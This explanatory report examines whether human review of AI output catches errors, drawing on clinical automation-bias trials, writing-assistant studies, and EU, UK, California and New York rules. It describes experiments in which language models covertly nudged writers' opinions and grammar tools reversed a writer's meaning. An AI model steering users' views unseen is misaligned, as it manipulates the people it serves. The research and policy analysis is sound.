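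The same counts imply that the model alone would have been right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than the doctors who used it. Other trials have found a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues later tested a more collaborative design with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then combined their views. *AI Consilium* reports that the clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but that clinicians and AI together did not do clearly better than the AI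 alone.

These results weaken the case for relying on human review to make diagnoses more accurate, at least when the written case includes everything relevant. A written case contains the facts its author thought important. In a clinic, the doctor may know things that nobody has told the model, such as that the patient lives alone or stopped taking her last tablets, and the model can't account for them.

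Some of the best evidence for human review comes from specialists working in their own field. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. Across 5,264 assisted readings, the diagnosis went from wrong to right with AI in 9.1% and from right to wrong in 0.6%, or about 15 corrections for every new mistake. But the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 readings, so the benefit came mostly from good advice, and the trial offers little evidence on whether pathologists would catch a less accurate model's errors.

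*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented content) in 6.5% of a model's responses. The cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations and made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. These results are encouraging because the model's output was text rather than a score. However, the true rate could be higher if the 6.5% counts only the hallucinations the cardiologists noticed.

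Less experienced doctors may benefit more from AI help but also face more risk from it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's list of possible diagnoses for rare blood diseases helped junior doctors but not specialists. Biased lists removed much of that benefit.

### Measures that raise the catch rate

A randomised trial gives some support for attaching warnings to individual answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial similar in design to the one in Pakistan. It gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a rating from three other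 AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement is about half the size of the 14-point loss that faulty advice caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models. Because the physicians saw the test accuracy and the ratings together, the trial can't show which one helped.

Software can also point to what a draft may have left out. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that highlights doubtful sentences in a medical summary and important sentences in the original record that the summary seems to omit. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without the highlights and 60.3% with them. Including omissions that the software identified raised the second figure to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. Missed omissions fell by more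 than half on the combined count, but by only about a fifth when counting just what clinicians detected themselves.

The highlights also become less useful as documents get longer. The system highlighted 26% of the source sentences for short radiology reports but 62% to 66% for long hospital records, so a doctor checking a long record would still have to reread most of it.

Links to sources are the most popular remedy, and Chanda and colleagues show why they can backfire. When the model was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors accepted the correction 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% otherwise. When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive sources at random,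 so the most persuasive wrong answers may have come on the hardest questions. Even so, a link is not enough by itself. A source about blood-pressure tablets in general might appear to support halving the dose even though it doesn't cover patients with this woman's kidney disease.

A second AI system can check the draft before the doctor sees it. The more sensitive of Fox and colleagues' two detectors flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. If a doctor catches a third of omissions and the software catches 37% of those she misses, together they catch about 58%. This assumes she acts on every flag and the two don't tend to miss the same omissions.

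False alarms put the first assumption in doubt. If 50 of 1,000 notes have an omission, the software will correctly flag about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 59 of the other 950. A doctor who finds that three out of four flags are false may soon dismiss them all. Using several different systems would catch more omissions, since Litvak's AI reviewers together found 93 of the 100 planted errors, but he didn't measure their false alarms.

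Hospitals could also plant a few errors in the drafts that doctors review, as the European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist suggests, and tell the doctors afterwards which ones they missed. This would give a hospital a regularly updated estimate of the share of errors its doctors catch, and might keep doctors alert by making errors less rare. None of the trials described here measured whether planted errors keep doctors alert, and a hospital would need to reliably remove any that doctors miss before they reach patients.

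## Is a drafting tool like a spell-checker?

Vendors of drafting tools can fairly ask why regulators should treat their products differently from spell-checkers. Both propose text that has no effect until a person accepts it, and the same language model can now do both jobs. Nobody expects a hospital to plant errors in its spell-checker to test whether doctors notice them, and Colorado's legislature left spell-checkers out of its AI law without conditions. If a drafting tool is only a more capable spell-checker, the same reasoning should apply to it.

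### What spell-checkers get wrong

A traditional spell-checker compares each word with a list. When a word isn't on the list, it marks the word and suggests listed words that differ by a few letters. Because it ignores what the sentence means, it misses wrong words that are on the list and marks correct words that aren't.

People accept bad corrections even in carefully edited text. Early spell-checkers were notorious for changing "cooperation" to "Cupertino", a city in California. In October 2005, the *New York Times* printed the comedian Stephen Colbert's invented word "truthiness" as "trustiness", Microsoft Word's first suggestion (Oxford University Press, 2007). Those two words differ by two letters, and the names of the blood-pressure drug hydralazine and the antihistamine hydroxyzine differ by three.

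Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and his colleagues tested how far people trust such software in an experiment published in 2005. They asked 65 American university students to correct a business letter in Word, with the spelling and grammar checker on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter had 15 trouble spots, five of each kind:

- real errors that the software marked
- correct passages that the software wrongly marked as errors
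- real errors that the software missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out"

The checker worked well on the errors it marked correctly. Students with weaker verbal test scores left far more of these errors than stronger students when working unaided, but did about as well with the software on. Students did worse with the software than without it when it marked correct passages as errors or missed real ones. Both groups spoiled correct passages because the software had marked them. The stronger students found the most unmarked errors when working unaided, but they left about twice as many with the checker on and lost their advantage.

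The San Mateo Daily Journal reported early figures for the 33 undergraduates. The stronger students averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while the weaker ones averaged 12.3 and 17. The letter contained as many false alarms and missed errors as useful warnings, and useful warnings are probably much more common in most real letters, so these totals don't show that spell-checkers make ordinary writing worse. But the students trusted the software both when it underlined text and when it didn't, which shows that automation bias doesn't require fluent prose or an impressive machine.

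The comparison with spell-checkers therefore does not support the idea that people review software's suggestions carefully. Legislators can leave spell-checkers unregulated for other reasons. A spell-checker's mistakes usually do little harm, and a writer who looks can check each one in a second.

### Four tests for writing software

Whether another tool shares a spell-checker's advantages depends on who supplied the content, how much the software changes, how easily a person can check the result, and whether errors are noticeable.

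| Tool | Who supplied the content | How much changes | What checking takes | Whether an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | The writer | One word at a time | A glance | Usually, unless the wrong word also fits |
| Grammar checker | The writer | A few words | Rereading the sentence | Less often, since the new sentence is grammatical |
| Predictive text | The writer and the software | A few words to a few sentences | Judging whether the suggestion is true and is what she wanted to say | Rarely |
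| Translation | The writer | Every word | Someone who reads both languages | Not to a writer who can't read the result |
| Transcription | The speakers | Speech becomes text | Replaying the recording | Only if the text is garbled |
| Summary | The source, but the software selects | Most of the text disappears | Rereading the source | Omissions don't |
| Full draft | Mostly the software | All the text is new | Looking up the facts and thinking through the advice | Rarely |

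The tools can't be ranked on a single scale from harmless to risky, because one that adds more content can be easier to check. A translation tool that works properly adds no content of its own, but a doctor who can't read Vietnamese can't check what it has written to her patient. She can read every sentence of a full draft in English, though it may contain much more that she never said.

The amount of change is the easiest of the four to measure and probably the worst guide to danger. Software can turn "do not halve the dose" into "halve the dose" by deleting two words. It can also change hundreds of words to give a page about clinic opening hours a friendlier tone without misleading anyone.

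For a rule that relies on human review, the difficulty of checking the output matters most. A writer can check a spelling correction at a glance because she already knows which word she meant. A doctor who reads "you can halve the dose" in a draft has nothing to compare it with unless she has already thought about the patient.

### When a grammar correction changes the conclusion

Older grammar checkers followed fixed rules and mostly changed only grammar, which is the assumption behind the second row of the table. A language model asked to correct a sentence writes a new one, which may differ from the original in more than grammar.

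*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and language models revised 86 essays about self-driving cars. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised them after an expert commented on each one. The researchers gave the same essays and comments to three small commercial models, with instructions that ranged from improving the whole essay to correcting only the grammar. To estimate how much each revision changed the meaning, they used software that places texts with similar meanings close together on a kind of map. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, even when told to make minimal changes or fix only the grammar.

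One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. A model told to correct the grammar wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is grammatical but reverses the student's comparison. It also dropped the "perhaps" and added a hope that people would one day "truly reap their advantages".

The study is good evidence that a grammar button can change a writer's meaning, but weaker evidence of how often it does. The experts' comments were often about content, so they conflicted with the instruction to leave the content alone. That can't fully explain the changes, because the models shifted the essays more when they had no comments. The map responds to style as well as meaning, so some of the distance may be harmless. Larger models might follow the instruction better, although a vendor may well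 choose a small, cheap model for a grammar button.

A vendor could fix much of this by showing each change separately, as spell-checkers do. The student would then see that the software had swapped "perks" and "cons" and could reject the change. If the software returns a clean new paragraph instead, she has to compare the two versions herself.

### Suggestions that arrive before the writer's own idea

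A spell-checker checks words the writer has already chosen, whereas predictive text suggests words before she has chosen any. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) tested whether such suggestions influence people. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others were split into two groups and saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, about a second and a half after they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

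Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. Participants who wrote with the model were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side its output supported. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the model favourable to social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The unfavourable model shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

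Laziness explains some of the effect on the posts. The model had the most influence on people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it still had about half as much influence on those who took four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers found that refusing suggestions doesn't protect people either. The study, which appeared in March 2026, involved more than 2,500 people and covered subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the model's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of them. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called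 them reasonable and balanced.

These results count against the claim that a suggestion has no effect until a person accepts it. An unaccepted suggestion doesn't change the document, but the person has still read it and may be influenced by it. However, researchers deliberately biased the models used in both experiments, so the results show what a slanted writing assistant could do, not what an ordinary one does.

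In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the influence works. They had 19 people write with a similar assistant and then explain their thinking while watching a replay of the session. Many described stopping their own train of thought to judge the suggestion. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing", one said, "I'm reading the sentence". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The participants felt in control throughout because they could always delete what they had accepted.

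The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment and found that people were more likely to write about a topic if it had appeared in a suggestion, even in sentences they typed themselves. This is weaker evidence than the interviews because the model based its suggestions on what the person had already written, so someone who was about to discuss cyberbullying would have been more likely to see a suggestion about it.

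Professional writing should meet a higher standard than not being wrong. Suppose the doctor answering the patient on blood-pressure tablets types "Dizziness is" and the software adds "a common side effect and usually settles within a few weeks". That is true of many patients, but if she accepts it because she sees nothing wrong with it, she may never ask whether this patient has fallen.

### How much the writer's own input helps

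An AI tool can write a full draft from a lot of human input or very little. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured what difference this makes. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political statements, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. One of three AI models then wrote a paragraph from only one of these inputs, and the writers had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 readers, who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted, rated their impressions of the writers.

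The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in small ways. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. Readers thought the AI-assisted writers were more confident (by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale), more informative (23.4) and more extreme in their politics (4.5). The average change across the 20 qualities measured on that scale depended on what the model had received:

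| What the model received | Average change in readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Only a number for how much the writer agreed | 10.5 points |
| The writer's bullet points | 10.2 points |
| The writer's full paragraph, to improve | 6.0 points |
| The writer's full paragraph, to rewrite | 4.8 points |

Writing the full text first helped a good deal, but writing bullet points hardly helped. A doctor who types "ok to halve, recheck in 2 wks" and has software expand it may feel that the letter is hers because she made the decision. On this evidence, her notes would do little to keep the letter's tone and apparent certainty close to her own.

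Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, which is fair for some of them. Most writers disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme. But the study compares two texts, and neither perfectly records what the writer thinks. Someone who writes hesitantly may hold a firm opinion that the AI version conveys better. About half of those who preferred the AI paragraph said it reflected their views more accurately.

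In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues got a result that seems opposite to Röttger's but is probably compatible with it. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Essays by those who used it heavily were 69% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without it. Röttger's models had to argue for the writer's position, whereas people in this experiment could give the chatbot an open question and get a balanced answer. The heavy users also chose to rely on the chatbot, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

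Professional writing shows a similar pattern. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, where a detection tool had classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. Among papers with at least one review of each kind, the reviews classified as AI-generated gave scores one point higher on average and focused less on whether the paper was clear and important. The reviewers who let AI write for them may already have been more lenient or less interested, but the researchers who submitted the papers still received different judgements.

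Galletta and colleagues wondered whether office software should carry a warning label, but later experiments suggest that a label wouldn't help much. When Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, they edited no more often than the earlier group had. A disclaimer also failed to protect people in the experiment that Science News describes. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the effect either. The researchers did reduce unwanted changes by training a second model to choose among several drafts, but writers liked the chosen drafts less.

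### The EU's line between editing and generating

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark the output in a form that other software can detect. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. It doesn't apply when the software only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user put in. Otherwise, the provider must mark the output even if a person reviews it, whereas California's AB 3030 drops its disclaimer requirement once a doctor approves the text.

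The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating new content. Software goes beyond standard editing if it materially changes the meaning, style or intent. The guidelines, which are not binding, sort common tools as follows:

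- Spell-checking, grammar correction, minor polishing, translation and transcription need no mark.
- Summaries need one, and so does paraphrasing or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning.
- Source code falls outside the duty altogether, however much of it the model wrote.

The Commission applies these categories to each output, so the same chatbot may have to mark a summary but not a spelling correction.

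The line makes sense for its purpose, which is to help people recognise text whose content comes from a machine. A faithful translation of a doctor's letter still contains the doctor's message, so the patient isn't deceived about who is advising her. The same logic explains the treatment of source code. A program that AI wrote may contain a dangerous bug, but few people will mistake it for a personal message.

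The line is a poor guide to which tools need careful checking. Translation software rewrites the whole text, often in a language the writer can't read. If it leaves the English word "once" in a Spanish instruction to take a tablet once a day, a Spanish reader may think it means eleven times a day, because "once" is Spanish for eleven. The Commission lists translations as exempt without requiring them to be accurate.

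The grammar exemption covers only corrections that leave the substance, meaning and style unchanged. But the provider has to design the marking before anyone uses the tool, and the experiment on students' essays shows that an instruction to correct grammar doesn't guarantee that only the grammar will change. A provider could mark any output that changes more than a certain share of the words, which would catch many rewrites but miss a deleted "not" that reverses a sentence's meaning.

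A mark might also make people check more carefully. In *Human or machine?*, a study of people who edit translations, 56 of the 60 participants said they check a text more closely when they believe AI produced it. But these are self-reports, and a warning didn't make Röttger's writers edit more. The mark required by Article 50(2) is also invisible without detection software, so an ordinary reader would look for it only if they already suspected that AI wrote the text.

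### Recording tools in the English health service

AI scribes combine several rows of the table, because they transcribe the consultation and most then summarise it or draft a letter. For a while, NHS England drew the line in the same place as the Commission. Its April 2025 guidance treated a tool as a medical device if it produced anything other than a verbatim transcript for medical use, according to Analinkumar and McCarron's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*.

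That changed on 29 July 2026, nine days after the date of the Commission's guidelines. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) treats transcription and summary tools alike: neither is a device if it only documents what happened in the consultation for a clinician to review. The same applies to a tool that drafts a discharge letter from the conversation and the patient's record, or one that suggests billing-style clinical codes for conditions the speakers named.

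A scribe becomes a device if the manufacturer intends it to do more than document, for example to suggest diagnoses or order tests by itself. Advertising can also make it a device. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe identical to an exempt one is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that summarising is more than clerical work. Summarising means deciding what is important enough to include, and a doctor may later base a diagnosis or treatment on the result. The college also worries that more responsibility for errors will fall on clinicians and hospitals. Its first point is correct and fits the third and fourth tests, because a doctor who reads a summary can't see what it leaves out.

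How much protection patients have lost is less clear. Suppliers previously had to register their scribes as Class I devices, the lowest class, to join the approved NHS list. That rule didn't guarantee independent testing, because outside bodies certify devices only from the next class up, but it did legally require suppliers to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. Some safeguards remain for every digital product the health service uses. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires suppliers to meet a clinical safety standard and tells hospitals to audit the notes. But much still depends on the reviewer, since NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospitals signed jointly with the MHRA, makes users responsible for reviewing and approving the output before anyone relies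 on it for care.

### Words that nobody said

The Commission and both versions of the British rule treat transcription as the safe case. This was reasonable when software that misheard a word usually produced obvious nonsense. Newer transcription software may use a generative model, which predicts likely words from the sound and the preceding words. During a pause or a burst of noise, the model has little speech to work from and can insert a plausible sentence that nobody said.

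The MHRA calls hallucination a well-known behaviour of generative AI and expects manufacturers to reduce the risk through design before they rely on warnings. But an invented sentence doesn't in itself make an AI scribe a medical device, because the manufacturer didn't intend it. Neither the MHRA nor the Commission sets an error rate above which transcription software loses its exemption. Even a low rate could matter. If software invented a sentence in one consultation in 200 (an illustrative figure), a practice with 100 consultations a day would get one every two days on average.

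Transcripts may receive less review than summaries. A ten-minute consultation produces roughly 1,500 words at ordinary speaking speed, and a doctor with 25 consultations would need more than four hours to replay them all. She is much more likely to read a short summary straight after the patient leaves, while she still remembers the conversation and might notice a symptom the patient never mentioned. But if the scribe writes its summary from a faulty transcript, the invented symptom may appear in both, and the transcript will seem to confirm the summary.

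NHS England warns of a subtler error, where a scribe records something hypothetical as a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose the patient on blood-pressure tablets asks, "What if it's my kidneys?", and the note lists kidney disease. The transcript could be perfect, and the error would come from the summary. A rule that treats transcription and summarizing alike ignores this difference, but exempting transcription would leave invented speech unregulated.

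The recording is the only independent check on either error, and it may be incomplete. BMJ's *AI scribes* reports experts' concern that some tools discard sound they classify as unnecessary before transcribing the rest. NHS England tells buyers to ask how long a supplier keeps the audio. Deleting it immediately protects the patient's privacy but leaves no way to confirm what she said. A supplier could instead keep it until the doctor approves the note and link each sentence to the matching moment in the recording. The doctor could then check a sentence in a few seconds, not much longer than it takes to check a spelling correction, but would still have to suspect an error first.

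## Can the law tell real review from nominal review?

Suppose a clinic in the EU uses a language model to write a public web page about what patients should do if their blood-pressure tablets make them dizzy. The clinic must label the page as AI-generated unless a doctor reviews it. The clinic therefore needs to know what counts as a review, as does any official who later checks whether one took place. California's legislature left this almost entirely undefined when it exempted patient messages that a provider has "read and reviewed". Other lawmakers and regulators have tried harder to define it.

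### The EU's test for published text

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires organisations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty is separate from the marking duty in Article 50(2). In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission interprets "public interest" broadly to include politics, public health, consumer safety and a listed company's reports to investors. Text counts as published only if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, so the rule covers a clinic's web page but not a doctor's reply to one patient.

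The clinic must meet two conditions to leave the label off. Someone must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. The Commission defines human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. These reviewers must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, having an editorial policy, running the text through review software, or approving it without engaging with its content doesn't count as review. The clinic also loses the exemption if a second AI system edits the articles and a human editor only glances over the grammar.

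The exemption lapses if AI changes the substance of the text after the reviewer approves it. Suppose the doctor approves the page, and a colleague then asks a chatbot to make it friendlier. If "phone us before changing your dose" becomes "feel free to adjust your dose", the doctor has not approved the new version. The clinic could still use software to fix the spelling, but somebody would have to compare the two versions, because experiments on grammar correction have shown that a model told to polish a text may change its meaning.

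This definition clearly excludes a two-second glance, so it improves on "read and reviewed". It is much less clear how an inspector would detect such a glance, since the finished page looks the same either way. The test sets no minimum time and requires no record of which facts the reviewer checked. A publisher can point to its professional standards or sign a voluntary code of practice. The test could easily loosen further. In one of its own examples, the Commission exempts AI-generated public safety warnings if a public official approved them and the relevant agency takes responsibility, without mentioning what the official checked. The Commission presumably assumes that the official examined the substance, but an inspector would need to verify that.

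Fact-checking also does little to catch omissions. A reviewer who examines the substance of the clinic's page should notice that it never tells patients to get urgent help if they faint, but a reviewer who only looks up each statement won't.

The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's Court of Justice could eventually interpret the exemption differently from the Commission. For now, the Commission expects publishers to publicly disclose the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. This gives a reader who finds a mistake someone to ask, though it doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the text.

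### How California narrowed its rules

Under California's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), a business that uses ADMT for a significant decision about someone's loan, housing, education, job or healthcare must assess the risks and notify the person beforehand. It must also let them opt out, with some exceptions, and explain the technology's logic on request (Faegre Drinker, *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, 2025). None of these duties applies if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision, so they all depend on how the regulations define review.

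The California Privacy Protection Agency originally planned to cover many decisions that people make with the help of software. Its *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024) included any technology that would "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", meaning that a person used its output as a key factor. A recruiter who relied mainly on a software score would have been covered even if she made every final decision. The draft excluded spell-checkers and spreadsheets, but only if businesses didn't use them to get around the rules. An employer that used spreadsheet formulas to choose whom to dismiss would still have been using automated decisionmaking technology.

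Businesses objected that the draft exceeded the California Privacy Protection Agency's authority. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, said it encroached on the work of the legislature and the governor. Another commenter, in a collection published by the agency, argued that the agency could regulate automated decisions but was trying to regulate human ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking* was milder, asking the agency to clarify "substantially facilitate" and concentrate on the riskiest uses.

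In May 2025 the agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace", which it defined as using the output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

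The California Privacy Protection Agency gave its reasons in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. It wanted to focus on a riskier use of the technology, make compliance simpler and bring the rules closer to those of other jurisdictions, and it left open the possibility of widening the definition later. In the same revision, it stopped requiring businesses to evaluate the need for human involvement when they assess risks, and it dropped a notice that people would have received after an adverse decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT rules.

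The final definition is narrower than the draft but stricter than "a human in the loop". The recruiter who opens only the top ten of 500 ranked applications may know what the ranking means and have the authority to overrule it. But for the other 490 applicants, she has analysed nothing except the ranking. On a natural reading, the software rejected them without human involvement, so the employer owes them the notice and the other protections. If she had skimmed each application for ten seconds, the answer would be much less certain.

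The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* responds to a second round of comments, on the narrower draft. Some businesses still found the definition too vague. They worried that nobody could review all "relevant" information, and proposed that reviewers analyse outputs "when appropriate" instead of checking every result. The agency kept its wording but said reviewers needn't analyse all the information. It also refused to limit the rules to fully automated systems.

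Critics on the other side said companies could now escape the rules with minimal human involvement. In its *Greenlining Comment to the CPPA Re Rulemaking* (2025), the Greenlining Institute worried that the California Privacy Protection Agency was putting industry's interests ahead of consumer protection. Others cited automation bias and asked the agency to require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time", along with a thorough description of how the software reaches its results. The agency declined, saying the duty to analyse the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources".

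That answer is useful, since a lawyer could quote it against an employer whose recruiter spends two seconds on each applicant. But the agency could easily have put the same words in the regulation, and neither the answer nor the regulation specifies how much time is necessary. The agency's definition covers what the reviewer knows, does and is allowed to do, although the agency called it a "clear performance-based standard". A performance-based standard would set a result, such as a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

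The agency also replied that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage", because a business that wrongly treats itself as exempt is breaking the law. This is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The business still makes the first judgement, and if it decides that its reviewers are sufficiently involved, applicants get no ADMT notice that might lead them to question that decision.

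### Meaningful involvement in data protection law

California's final wording aligns more closely with the focus on fully automated decisions in the EU's GDPR and its British counterpart, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. The GDPR's rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and European data protection regulators have long interpreted this to include decisions with only token human involvement. Their 2018 guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

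The Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks scores predicting how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman would have had to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

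The ruling complicates the comparison with California, because a score on which a bank draws strongly sounds a lot like the "key factor" in the draft that California abandoned. In this respect, the agency's narrowing moved its rules away from European law. Both sides in California referred to European law. The commenter who accused the agency of regulating human decisions called "automated decisionmaking" a term from European privacy law, while some critics of the narrowing asked the agency to align its definition with the GDPR.

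Courts can identify nominal review in individual cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their involvement was not much more than symbolic. The drivers had to sue to get that finding, and most people who receive an automated refusal won't sue.

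Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or don't qualify. The Act also lets organisations make more decisions without a person when those decisions don't rely on sensitive data such as health records, provided they tell people, let them contest the result and offer human intervention. Organisations therefore have less reason to pretend that someone reviewed a decision, though they could still avoid those safeguards by doing so.

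Before the Act, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote the guidance that comes closest to a test an inspector could apply. The Office warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system's outputs and can't show that they genuinely assessed them.

| Rule | Who must review | What the reviewer must do | What the organisation avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
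| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement | Examine the substance and at least check the facts | A label |
| California's ADMT regulations | Someone who can interpret the output and change the decision | Analyse the output and other relevant information | The ADMT risk assessment, notice, opt-out and explanation |
| GDPR, as regulators read it | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision | Consider all the relevant data | Restrictions on solely automated decisions |
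| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Be meaningfully involved | Safeguards for solely automated decisions |

An investigator can check most of the second column from job descriptions, training records and a few interviews. A company can satisfy everything except the third column on paper. The third column separates real review from nominal review, but it describes work that goes on mostly in the reviewer's head.

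### What happened when New York employers judged for themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, but only if employers rely on them heavily enough. Since July 2023, employers that use a covered tool have had to pay for an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their website and notify candidates.

New York City's AI hiring law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or from other factors. Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight,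 an interview 45% and references 15%. The law doesn't cover the tool, but it would if the employer swapped the first two weights. *Null Compliance* (2024) observes that two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their procedures.

For that study, 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might have done the audit and hidden it. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers who comply but not the ones who don't.

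The 18 audits alone don't show how widely employers complied, because that depends on how many of the 391 employers used tools covered by the law. If half did, about 9% of those employers had posted an audit. If only one in twenty did, about 92% had. The true share using covered tools is unknown, and only the employers could supply it.

Nearly all the audits that employers did publish reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, so if it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish them. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing bias could help someone bring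 a far more expensive discrimination case.

More time didn't obviously solve the problem. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit up to November 2024 and found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

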